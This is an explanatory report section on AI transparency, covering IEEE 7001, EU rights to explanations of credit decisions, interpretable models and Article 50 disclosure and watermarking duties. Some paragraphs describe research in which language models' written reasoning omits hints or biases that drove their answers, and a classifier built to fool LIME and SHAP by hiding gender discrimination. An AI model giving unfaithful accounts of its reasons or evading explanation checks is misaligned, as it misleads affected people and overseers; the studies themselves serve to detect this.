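A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it meets level 1 for a single group. The invented agent would comply through its help pages alone, and so would practically any robot on the market, since Winfield and colleagues expect all of them to come with a manual. They say that a bare statement of compliance would be "misleading" and that the correct description is the full set of results. They defend the low threshold on the grounds that minimal transparency may be adequate for a harmless system with a narrow use, and that an ethical risk assessment should determine whether it is. This is a reasonable answer for a buyer or regulator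 who asks for all five results. It is less helpful to a consumer who sees only "complies with IEEE 7001" on a box, because a very opaque product could truthfully carry that label.

A more serious objection is that the levels do not test whether an explanation is correct. The standard's definition of transparency excludes false information, and the text that Schor and colleagues quote also says designers should avoid information that is "technically true" but misleadingly framed. Someone who relied on the definition could therefore reject the agent's story about the reviews. But the user levels require only that the system can give an explanation, and an assessor could confirm this without checking any answer against the real cause.

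Winfield and colleagues recognise some of the danger. They note that a system may misinterpret its own behaviour, and they cite research in which tools for explaining a model led people to trust it too much. Users who receive fluent but wrong answers may then be worse off than users who have only a manual, even though their system meets a higher level. The closest thing in the standard to a test of accuracy is the separate evidence for investigators and certifiers, which could expose a false explanation if somebody compared the two.

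The higher levels also required techniques that were not ready in 2021, as Winfield and colleagues concede for the "why" and "what if" functions and for the more demanding checks on systems that learn. Yet the standard, as quoted by Schor and colleagues, describes all levels as "judged to be technically feasible". Both statements can be true if "feasible" means possible in principle, but a designer who read only the standard might have expected to find methods that did not yet exist in usable form.

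They respond that an assessment is useful even when the result is poor, especially when it exposes gaps in the transparency of machine learning. A company that reports a 0 for investigators has at least disclosed that its system keeps no usable record. Language models have since made levels 3 and 4 for users much easier to reach, because a chatbot can answer either kind of question in ordinary language. This weakens the complaint that the levels are unattainable, but makes the lack of a test for accuracy more important.

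### What designers thought of the user levels

The main independent evaluation suggests the levels are also harder to apply than the phrase "measurable, testable" implies. Between September and December 2021, before the standard came out, Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design, build or manage such systems and interviewed 22 of them. Of the 36 who answered the relevant questions, 30 agreed that designing transparency for users is important and 23 found it difficult.

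Each interviewee considered one of two scenarios from the standard's appendices, either a video website explaining its moderation decisions to the people who upload videos or a loan company explaining credit scores to applicants. The standard recommends levels 1, 2 and 3 for users in both scenarios. The researchers showed each interviewee one of these levels and asked whether it was clear and appropriate. Four found the level they saw appropriate, eleven found it appropriate under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

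Some objections concerned usefulness. One product manager said that a rejected loan applicant needs to know what to do next, and that an explanation without this only lets the company justify itself. A data scientist thought that an explanation after the fact would frustrate people who had already put work into a video, and that they should know the criteria beforehand. The standard's scenario does mention being able to ask in advance whether a video is likely to cause problems, but that sounds more like level 4 than any of the three levels it recommends.

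Other interviewees questioned whether the levels were testable. A software engineer with 30 years' experience considered level 1, "accessible information", and asked what kind of users it was for, what they needed to know, and whether any of them had a disability. Without those details, the engineer could not say whether a system met the level. This objection directly challenges the standard's method, which relies on a yes-or-no answer for each property. Winfield and colleagues reported a similar difficulty in drafting the standard. It was sometimes hard to foresee what a group would want transparency for, which made it hard to determine what to require and how to measure compliance.

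The survey results also cast doubt on the order of the levels. The standard describes each level as typically more challenging than the one before, but respondents considered level 2 harder to provide than level 3 or 4.

| User level | Respondents who called it somewhat or extremely difficult |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 32 |
| 2 | 16 of 32 |
| 3 | 11 of 31 |
| 4 | 12 of 31 |
| 5 | 26 of 32 |

Few of the 40 respondents expected to use the levels. Ten said they were likely to provide level 2, ten level 3, fourteen level 4 and ten level 5. The most common obstacle was lack of time, which 24 named, followed by conflicts with other priorities. Eighteen of the 22 interviewees used no standards when they designed the parts of a system that users see.

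These results are better evidence of how designers react to the levels than of how well the levels work. The sample was small and came largely from the lead researcher's contacts, and most participants were in Europe. Several said language barriers affected their understanding of the survey. More importantly, each interviewee judged only one level, while the standard recommends three together. Someone who dismissed an interactive simulation for loan applicants might have accepted it alongside a clear written guide and an explanation of each decision. Schor and colleagues say they did not set out to assess the standard as a whole, and they did not test the levels for the other four groups.

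### Use since publication

There is little evidence that anyone has applied the standard to real products. Published work includes a research experiment and several descriptions of the standard, but no independent assessment of a commercial system on all five scales has become a reference point for the field.

*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a data set from an experiment on how people react to a humanlike service robot. In one condition, the researchers used IEEE 7001 to make the robot more transparent to users and bystanders. They had it give more and better information, supported by gestures and by signs in the room. The experiment shows that a team can turn the standard into design choices, but it does not show whether the standard's levels help an outsider judge a product.

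Reviews describe the standard's content more than its effects. Lund, Bevara and colleagues (2025), in *Standards, frameworks, and legislation for artificial intelligence (AI) transparency*, call it a "critical advancement" but give no example of a company or regulator that has used it. They also merge its five separate scales into one. Winfield and colleagues say only that safety-critical systems would generally require higher levels, but Lund and colleagues describe those levels as mandatory for critical systems such as autonomous vehicles. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* also lists the standard, though this does not show that anyone has used it.

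The wider research literature has a similar weakness. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* reviews 28 studies and finds that 19 refer to legal or ethical frameworks, but few trace their measures to specific obligations. It also finds persistent gaps in benchmarking and in including the people concerned.

Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the standard's success by whether it was applied to real systems and whether versions were developed for particular fields, which they expected to have numbers such as 7001.1 and 7001.2. The IEEE lists no other standards or current projects from the working group. Companies have little legal incentive to adopt the standard, since following it does not create a presumption that they comply with the AI Act.

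Researchers have continued to compare the needs of different groups, though not always with a scale. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (2026) examines 13 features of generative AI. People may encounter six of these while using a system, such as source citations and confidence indicators. The other seven concern governance and include independent audits and ways to seek recourse. The comparison covers a low-stakes task and a higher-stakes scenario tailored to each group. The user levels in IEEE 7001 do not mention citations or confidence, so a chatbot that provided both would not necessarily score higher.

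Newer standards take other approaches. ISO/IEC (2025), from two international standards bodies, offers a common vocabulary for what organisations disclose about their systems, without prescribing how to implement it. In November 2025 the IEEE approved a project on its *Standard for Requirements and Classification of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems*, which is to define what a system must do to count as partially or fully explainable. Another IEEE project deals more directly with agents. Its draft requirements include tracing an agent's actions back to the user's prompt, and its proposed measurements include how often a system makes unsupported claims.

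## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

IEEE 7001 can establish that a system gives people reasons, but not that the reasons are correct or that anyone has a right to hear them. Both matter to the loan applicant in the earlier example. The bank's model refused her because of her postcode, but the bank told her it was because of her income. What she can demand depends on which text she relies on, and the kind of model the bank uses largely determines whether it can answer truthfully.

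### What the EU Guidelines ask of the bank

Under the EU Guidelines, people should be able to demand a "suitable explanation" whenever an AI system significantly affects their lives. The explanation should be timely and fit the recipient's expertise. A loan refusal would normally qualify, so the applicant should receive a short explanation in plain language, soon enough to correct a mistake or try another lender. The Guidelines set no deadline and do not list what an explanation must contain.

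If the bank's model is a "black box", whose individual outputs nobody can explain, the group accepts traceability, auditability and open communication instead, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The bank might then tell the applicant what kinds of data the model uses, how often it rejects people who would have repaid, and that an outside firm audits it every year. This would help her judge the model in general, but it would not tell her whether her postcode mattered, so she would not know what to contest.

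### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives the applicant enforceable rights. Article 22 prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. A bank that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the applicant have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision.

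The GDPR mentions an explanation of automated decisions only in recital 71, not in Article 22, and recitals create no duties. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi therefore argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the law gave people no right to have an individual decision explained. Others pointed to Article 15(1)(h), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Two judgments have since settled much of this dispute.

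The first case also began when a lender refused a loan, this time to a woman known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret and said that the lenders made the decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the bank, not the agency, would have to disclose the information behind the score, which the bank generally doesn't have.

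An applicant whose bank buys scores from an agency can therefore ask the agency for an explanation. The position is similar when a bank's staff almost always follow the bank's own model, but the judgment did not deal with that arrangement. If an employee weighs the score against other evidence and often departs from it, the decision is probably outside Article 22.

The second judgment clarified what information the person must receive. A mobile phone company refused CK, an Austrian customer, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her little about its method except that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her even suggested that her credit standing was very good.

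In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU found that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both the mechanism behind an automated decision and its result. The organisation must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula or a description of every computing step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the organisation from explaining it. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

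This goes further than the EU Guidelines. The bank could not give the applicant only audits and general information about its model. If the postcode made the difference, the bank's letter, which mentions only income, gives a false reason and does not explain the procedure "actually applied". A court might accept a statement that she would have received the loan with the same income but a different postcode.

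The German provision at issue in SCHUFA barred companies from scoring people on address data alone, and required them to notify people beforehand if they used addresses at all. The referring court seriously doubted that this provision was compatible with the GDPR.

### Trade secrets

The bank might object that an explanation would reveal how its model works. In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court held that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access that would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that EU law does not permit such a blanket rule.

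This procedure resembles the use of a "public interest steward" in EAD, because a third party examines information that others are not allowed to see. But here the third party has legal powers, and the company cannot decide for itself that secrecy takes priority.

The applicant may still be unable to check the explanation. The expert appointed by the Austrian court thought CK should receive the formula, the value assigned to each factor, and a list of scores covering six months before and after her own, so that she could test the explanation's accuracy. The Court of Justice required less than this, asking for an intelligible explanation and leaving disputes about protected material to authorities and courts. If an explanation is plausible but false, nobody with access to the model will check it until the applicant suspects a problem.

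### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 covers a wider range of decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer takes a decision "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in any listed use except critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

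Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated, so it would help the applicant most if a loan officer read the model's output and then made a real choice. The bank would have to say, for example, whether the officer had treated the score as decisive or as one factor among several. Article 86 does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms in society, published an argument that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because of this exception and because it covers only high-risk systems.

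The Court has not yet ruled on how much "main elements" covers. On a narrow reading, a bank might name income and debts but leave out the postcode, even if the postcode changed the outcome. BEUC (2026), the European federation of consumer organisations, argues that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively, which would require the bank to include the postcode.

### What changed in 2026

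The July 2026 amendment to the AI Act left these GDPR provisions alone, but a separate proposal would change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the Commission's version would abandon the article's current structure of a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi later reported in *The Digital Omnibus* that a draft of the member states' first compromise text omitted this change. The Council of the EU announced the states' common position on 21 October in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The states still had to negotiate with the other institutions, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the existing Article 22 continued to apply.

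It is less clear when Article 86 takes effect. The amendment did not change its wording or postpone Chapter IX of the Act, which contains it. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, which would include Article 86. But the right it grants concerns high-risk systems, and the amending regulation on EUR-Lex moved the rules that classify listed uses as high-risk to 2 December 2027. Credit assessment is one of those uses, according to the National Law Review.

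The Act's exemption for older systems makes the earlier date nearly irrelevant. Read literally, it exempts every credit model now in use from Article 86 until the model's design changes significantly. Even in 2029, an applicant might have no right under Article 86 because the bank still uses an old model. Tech Policy Press describes the lack of retroactive effect as "a structural gap in the law". The GDPR has no such exemption, so for now it is the applicant's most useful source of rights.

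| Source | When it covers the refusal | What the applicant could obtain | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Guidelines | The refusal significantly affects her life | A timely explanation in plain language or, for a black box, information about the system, its records and its audits | Voluntary |
| GDPR, Articles 15(1)(h) and 22 | The model decides alone, or the lender draws strongly on another company's score | An account of which data the model used and how; usually also human intervention and a chance to contest the refusal | In force |
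| AI Act, Article 86 | The bank bases its decision on a high-risk system's output, and no other EU law gives the same right | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |

### Models that people can read directly

To comply with the GDPR right, the bank must be able to find out what its model did. This is straightforward with an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow. Suppose the bank uses a scorecard that approves applicants with at least 60 points. An applicant gets 20 points for income, 15 for her existing debts, 15 for time in her job and 5 for her postcode, a total of 55. If she lived across the river, her postcode would have earned 15 points instead of 5, and she would have got the loan. This explanation is correct because it describes the calculation the bank used to make the decision.

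A correct explanation can still be selective. If the next income band earned 30 points instead of 20, the bank could truthfully write that she would have received the loan with a higher income, again without mentioning her postcode. A statement of what would have changed the result is therefore safer with a list of all the data the bank used, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment also supports including one. Even the full scorecard does not show why people in her postcode default more often, or whether it is fair to hold that against her.

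### Explanations made after the decision

Many lenders use models that combine hundreds of decision trees, which nobody can read in this way. Their developers often apply a second program to explain a result afterwards. LIME creates many slightly altered copies of the application, records the model's answers, and fits a simple model to them. SHAP divides the difference between the applicant's score and an average score among the inputs, so that

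her score = average score + contribution of income + contribution of debts + … + contribution of postcode.

The contributions always add up correctly, but the size of each one depends on how the program estimates what the model would have done without that input. It might, for instance, replace her postcode with those of other borrowers, creating combinations of postcode and income that rarely occur. The equation can therefore make the explanation look more precise than it is.

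In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) showed that a company could fool the programs used to explain its classifier's decisions. In one test, they used data on 1,000 German borrowers to build a classifier that decided real applications by gender. When it detected the artificial copies that the explanation programs generate, it used a harmless factor instead. The programs often ranked that factor as the most important. The test shows that an explanation can hide discrimination, but not that banks do this.

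Even honest developers can find that different programs explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 84% said they encountered such disagreements in their work. Many chose between explanations by personal preference or rules of thumb. A bank whose programs disagree could choose the explanation that is easiest to defend.

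A more reliable check is to run the model again with only the postcode changed. If the refusal becomes an approval, the postcode made the difference in this case, whatever happens inside the model. The test does not reveal all the model's logic, and other data, such as where the applicant shops, may substitute for her postcode. But the bank can run the test on any model that gives the same answer to the same input, and an authority can repeat it. The test also fits the form of explanation the Court suggested for credit profiles.

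### A language model's own account of its reasons

A bank could instead ask a language model to assess the application and write the letter. The letter would be easy to read, but the model generates its reasons much as it generates any other text, so they may not match the process that led to the refusal.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave two models pairs of multiple-choice questions that were identical except that one version contained a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When the hint made a model switch to the suggested answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint was also longer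 on average, so the amount of detail in an explanation is a poor sign of its accuracy.

Those models date from early 2025, and answering an exam question with a planted hint is quite different from making a credit decision. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used a more realistic task, having language models screen job candidates whose details were varied to signal race or gender. Once they added realistic information about the employer and told the models to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning gave no sign that race or gender had affected their decisions.

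*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, covers loan approval, hiring and university admissions. Their program generates a list of factors that might influence a model, creates versions of each application that differ in one factor, and tests whether the decisions change significantly. It then checks whether that factor appears in the model's reasoning. Across the three tasks, it found influences that were missing from the reasoning, including writing formality and proficiency in English. An applicant could therefore be refused a loan partly because of how she wrote, but receive a letter that attributes the refusal to her income.

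Language models are also unreliable at the kind of explanation the Court suggested. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked models to change the details of a case so that their own prediction would be different. The models usually succeeded, but changed far more than necessary. When asked for the smallest change that would work, they typically changed too little and their prediction stayed the same. A bank that let a model write "you would have qualified with €200 more a month" would need to run the application again with the extra €200 to check.

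These experiments show that a reader cannot tell correct stated reasons from false ones by the text alone, but that comparing decisions on altered applications can expose the false ones. They do not show that stated reasons are always wrong.

Researchers have also tried to check explanations by looking inside the network. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the sum and another worked out its last digit. When the model was asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the method taught at school, carrying the one. Tracing the calculation allowed the researchers to compare it with the model's explanation, but they reported that their methods gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

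Later research has not produced a full explanation. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. The company's interpretability team was shifting to safety work that could produce results within 18 months. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text were proving more tractable, and Anthropic already used them as a basis for monitoring its models, but the team did not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A bank could use such a tool to look for signs of a hidden influence, but not to guarantee that its letter gives the true reason.

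### Whether explainability costs accuracy

In the EU Guidelines, the AI HLEG warned that making a system more explainable may reduce its accuracy, and that organisations might have to trade one for the other. For the bank, lower accuracy would mean more loans to people who default and more refusals of people who would have repaid. Applicants who would have repaid therefore have an interest in accuracy too, so an explanation would not automatically be worth the loss.

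The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin disputes that such a choice usually exists. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), she argues that complex models often have no significant advantage on structured data with meaningful features. A loan application is data of this kind because it is a table of incomes, debts and payment dates, each of which means something by itself, unlike a pixel in a photograph.

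A 2018 competition tested the argument on real credit data. The credit-scoring company FICO released records of home-equity borrowers and asked entrants to build a black box that predicted default, then explain it. As Rudin and Radin recount in *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI When We Don't Need To?* (2019), Rudin's team submitted an interpretable model instead, because it was about as accurate as the black boxes they had tried. The evidence comes from one data set, and the team had a stake in the result.

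*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 sets of tabular data, in 68,500 runs. An additive model has a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

Some evidence also supports the AI HLEG's position. *Benchmarking state-of-the-art classification algorithms for credit scoring* (Lessmann, Baesens and colleagues, 2015) tested 41 methods on eight credit data sets. Several predicted default significantly better than logistic regression, which was the industry standard and is easy to interpret. The best performers included combinations of many different models, which are very hard to explain. Even a small improvement can be worth a lot of money to a bank with millions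 of customers.

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look because they cover different simpler methods. Lessmann and colleagues used traditional logistic regression as their benchmark, while Kruschel and colleagues included newer additive models that can capture curves and thresholds. A bank that compares its black box only with an old scorecard may therefore overestimate how much accuracy it would lose with an explainable model. Explainable models also vary in how easy they are to read. An additive model with 100 inputs is harder to explain to an applicant than a scorecard with four, even if a specialist can inspect both.

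For loans, the bank should therefore have to show that the trade-off exists in its own data before relying on it. The assessment list in the EU Guidelines comes close to this with its question about whether developers tried to use the simplest and most interpretable model possible. The AI HLEG's warning is more convincing for speech, images and long documents, where neural networks far outperform interpretable models. If the bank still prefers a black box for loans, it must still explain a refusal where the GDPR right applies, and it must find a method accurate enough to show the applicant how her postcode affected the decision.

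## Telling people that they are dealing with a machine

People can ask for an explanation of an automated decision only if they know software was involved. Several ethics texts therefore include a simpler requirement, that a machine should not pass for a person. Their wording differs, which affects what a designer has to do.

In 2010 experts convened by a British research council, the EPSRC, drew up principles for robotics. One principle is that designers should not make robots deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that a robot's machine nature should be transparent. In 2016 the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a "Turing Red Flag" law. The name refers to Alan Turing's test of whether a computer can pass for a person, and to a British law of 1865 that required someone to walk ahead of each motor vehicle with a red flag. Under Walsh's proposal, people should be unlikely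 to mistake an autonomous system for anything else, and the system should identify itself at the start of any interaction. A driverless car, for example, would signal to other road users that no human was driving.

The first level for the public in IEEE 7001 only requires a system to identify itself as a machine. The EU Guidelines state that AI systems should not represent themselves as humans, and that people have a right to know when they are interacting with an AI system. They add that organisations should let people choose to deal with a human instead where fundamental rights require it.

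The British principle and Walsh's proposal concern how a machine looks and behaves, while the first level of IEEE 7001 requires only a notice. RoboTED, the fictional teddy bear, meets that level by announcing that it is a robot when it wakes. A child who hears this every morning may still believe that the bear loves them, which is the kind of deception the British principle was meant to prevent.

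Supporters give three main reasons for disclosure. First, someone who takes a machine for a person has been deceived, even if no harm follows. Second, people need to know what they are dealing with to decide freely whether to continue, or what to reveal about themselves. Third, a caller who knows that a friendly voice belongs to a program can decide how far to trust its advice. This last argument depends on people knowing how reliable such programs are, which they can't learn from a notice that they are dealing with one.

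### The duties in Article 50

Article 50 of the AI Act turns the ethical rule into several legal duties, which have applied since 2 August 2026. The table is based on the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) ("the Article 50 guidelines").

| Subject | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
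| Systems that interact directly with people | Provider | Design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with AI | The interaction is obviously with AI |
| Synthetic audio, images, video and text | Provider | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial | The system only helps with standard editing, or does not substantially alter the input |
| Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | Deployer | Inform the people exposed to the system | – |
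| Deepfakes | Deployer | Disclose to the audience that the content is artificial or manipulated | Lighter disclosure for evidently artistic, satirical or fictional works |
| Text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose to readers that AI generated or manipulated it | A person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility |

All five duties also have exceptions for systems that the law allows authorities to use against crime. A police force may use an undercover chatbot in an investigation, but a chatbot through which the public reports crimes must identify itself.

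The information must be clear and reach people no later than their first interaction or exposure. For machine-readable marks, which nobody can see, the European Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment someone decides to check the content with a detection tool. A viewer who never checks may therefore never learn that an unlabelled picture is synthetic.

The duty on emotion recognition covers systems that infer feelings or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. Biometric categorisation uses such data to sort people into groups, for example by age. A museum that estimates visitors' ages from camera images could put a notice at every entrance to the room. Article 50 does not require the museum to explain why it estimates ages, although data protection law may. A notice also does not legalise a banned use such as reading employees' emotions at work.

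The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated audio, image or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The Commission takes "existing" to include things that could plausibly exist, so a realistic video of an invented person can qualify. Content can be a deepfake even if the deployer did not intend to deceive anyone. An advertisement showing mice arguing about cheese is not a deepfake, but one that uses AI to make a product look better than it is counts as one.

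These labelling duties bind only deployers, and someone who uses AI for purely personal purposes is not one. Article 50 therefore does not require a private individual to label a deepfake they post on social media. The company that provides the software must still have embedded a machine-readable mark in the deepfake. A social media platform that only distributes the deepfake is not a deployer either, and the Commission can only encourage it to preserve the mark.

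The grace period for older systems, which ended on 2 December, covered only this marking duty. An older chatbot that also generated images therefore had to identify itself four months before it had to mark its images. Providers do not have to mark output generated before 2 August, but a deployer who publishes an older AI-written text after that date may have to label it. The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

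### The guidelines and the code of practice

The Article 50 guidelines explain whom the duties cover, but they are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission approved their content on 20 July and stated in its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) that they would apply only after formal adoption in all languages. By 5 November, the page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) offered 23 language versions and described the text as adopted, without giving a date.

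A separate code covers how to mark and label AI-generated content. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out one group of measures for providers and another for deployers. Six independent experts appointed by the Commission's AI Office wrote it, and the Commission published the final version on 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The code does not cover chatbots' duty to identify themselves, emotion recognition or biometric categorisation.

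The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, so signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance. Companies that do not sign must show that their own methods are adequate, and the Commission expects them to compare those methods with the code's.

On 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, up from about 190 at the end of July. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, and some signed both. The providers include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and the deployers include Lufthansa, Getty Images and the European Court of Auditors. The list covers much of the leading AI industry, but only a tiny fraction of the organisations that publish AI-generated material.

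### How marking and labelling work

Marks are meant for software to read, unlike labels, which people see. For most images, audio and video, the code requires two marks. The first is metadata stored in the file, which states that AI generated or altered the content. A digital signature makes tampering evident. But metadata is easy to lose, since a screenshot of a picture is a new file without the original's metadata. Providers must therefore also embed an imperceptible watermark in the pixels or sound itself, which a detector can pick up.

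Google already had tools for both. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names SynthID, the company's watermarking technology, and C2PA, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. The code does not prescribe either.

Text in a chat window cannot carry metadata, so the watermark has to be in the choice of words. In a simplified version, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two random halves before each word, and slightly favours one half. A person without the key would pick about 100 of 200 words from the favoured halves. If a text has 130, someone with the key can be fairly confident that a machine wrote it, because chance would produce that many in fewer than one in 10,000 human texts. In a 20-word message, the same preference yields 13 favoured words instead of 10, and chance produces 13 or more about 13% of the time.

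This is why the code exempts very short text, currently under 200 tokens (words or parts of words). Many emails and social media posts fall below that limit. Some critics also feared that watermarks would make AI writing worse. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported that experts rejected this, and that Anthropic had set out how it would mark text from its model Claude.

Marks are useful only if people can check them. Bontcheva and colleagues require signatories to offer a detection tool, free in most cases. But signatories may restrict detectors for plain-text watermarks to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators, because the results are less reliable and could mislead the public. An ordinary reader who suspects a long message came from a machine may therefore have no way to check.

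Each company's detector usually recognises only that company's watermark, and readers rarely know which company's model may have produced the content. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their detectors work together, for instance through a shared service or a public signal in the content that identifies the right tool. The code also requires marks to survive compression, cropping, paraphrasing and deliberate attacks as far as technically feasible, but it sets no maximum error rate. Until recognised tests exist, companies measure performance against their own benchmarks.

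Labels are technically simpler. Under the code, deployers should use a free EU icon or an equivalent, with the capital letters "AI" as its main element. The icon should be visible without a click and, for video, reappear after interruptions. Two versions add the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests in several member states, people noticed all the designs easily but found those with an added word clearer. The code includes no figures from these tests.

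### Three hard cases

A system need not identify itself as a machine if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. The European Commission does not think this exempts most chatbots, even though the people who open them generally know what they are. It wants to limit the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt", and says providers cannot rely on it if users include children or others to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with a machine. A coding assistant available only to professional developers qualifies, as do computer-controlled characters in a single-player game.

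This is stricter than the wording of the Act suggests. A test based on a reasonably well-informed person normally allows for some misunderstanding by people who know less, so a court might be more lenient with providers. The dispute matters little for an ordinary chatbot, because one prominent sentence before the conversation is usually enough. Calling the chatbot an "assistant" or putting the disclosure in the terms of use is not enough. AI companions and systems that give financial or health advice will probably need to repeat the notice, because users may form attachments or be misled. Any system must also disclose that it is a machine when someone asks.

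The hypothetical personal agent in the IEEE 7001 example sends strangers unlabelled emails in its user's name. If the user is acting privately, she has no duty under Article 50, but the company that provides the agent does. The Commission expects the company to design the agent to identify itself as a machine whenever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, and a label at the top of the email would be enough.

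The Commission also wants the agent to name the person it acts for. This is sensible, because a stranger who receives an offer needs to know who will be bound by it. But Article 50 only requires that people be informed they are interacting with an AI system, so a provider could argue that the guidelines go beyond the law.

If a user reads an AI agent's draft, corrects it and sends it herself, the recipient is corresponding with her and the agent need not identify itself. The mere possibility of human review does not remove the agent's duty to do so. The case is less clear if she approves thirty drafts with one click, but the Commission requires a person to have "properly reviewed" the output, which suggests that the agent should still identify itself.

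Article 50 does not apply if only machines read the email. Walsh's proposal would have covered this case because it requires a system to identify itself to any other agent, human or machine.

Suppose a health website has a model write an article on how diets affect a disease, and an editor revises it. Because the subject is a matter of public interest, the website must label the article as AI-generated unless the editor has examined the substance and someone holds editorial responsibility. The Commission says that this review must at least include fact-checking, and that correcting the grammar is not enough. If the website has the model rewrite the introduction after the editor has approved the article, the exception no longer applies.

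Under the exception, the website need not tell readers how the article was written, but someone must take responsibility for it. That is reasonable for readers who mainly want to know whether the advice is sound. It is less helpful to those who want to know whether a human wrote the article. Readers also cannot see how thorough the review was, and a regulator may find this hard to establish too, because the code does not require the website to document individual reviews.

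The exception covers only text. If the same editor approves a realistic AI-generated photograph of a patient, the website must label the picture even though the article below it has no label. The model's provider must still watermark the draft, though heavy editing could remove the watermark.

### Whether labels change belief or trust

The case for labels depends on people noticing them and adjusting their judgement. Experiments suggest that people often do react, though not always as lawmakers intend.

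*People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even if True or Human-Made, Because They Assume Full AI Automation* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports an experiment in which 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated headlines. Labelling a headline as AI-generated made people rate it as less accurate and less worth sharing. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. It was similar for true and false headlines, so the label did not help people tell them apart. Participants assumed that AI had written the labelled headlines without human supervision. The words "generated" and "modified" on the EU icon may reduce this misunderstanding, but neither shows how much a person checked.

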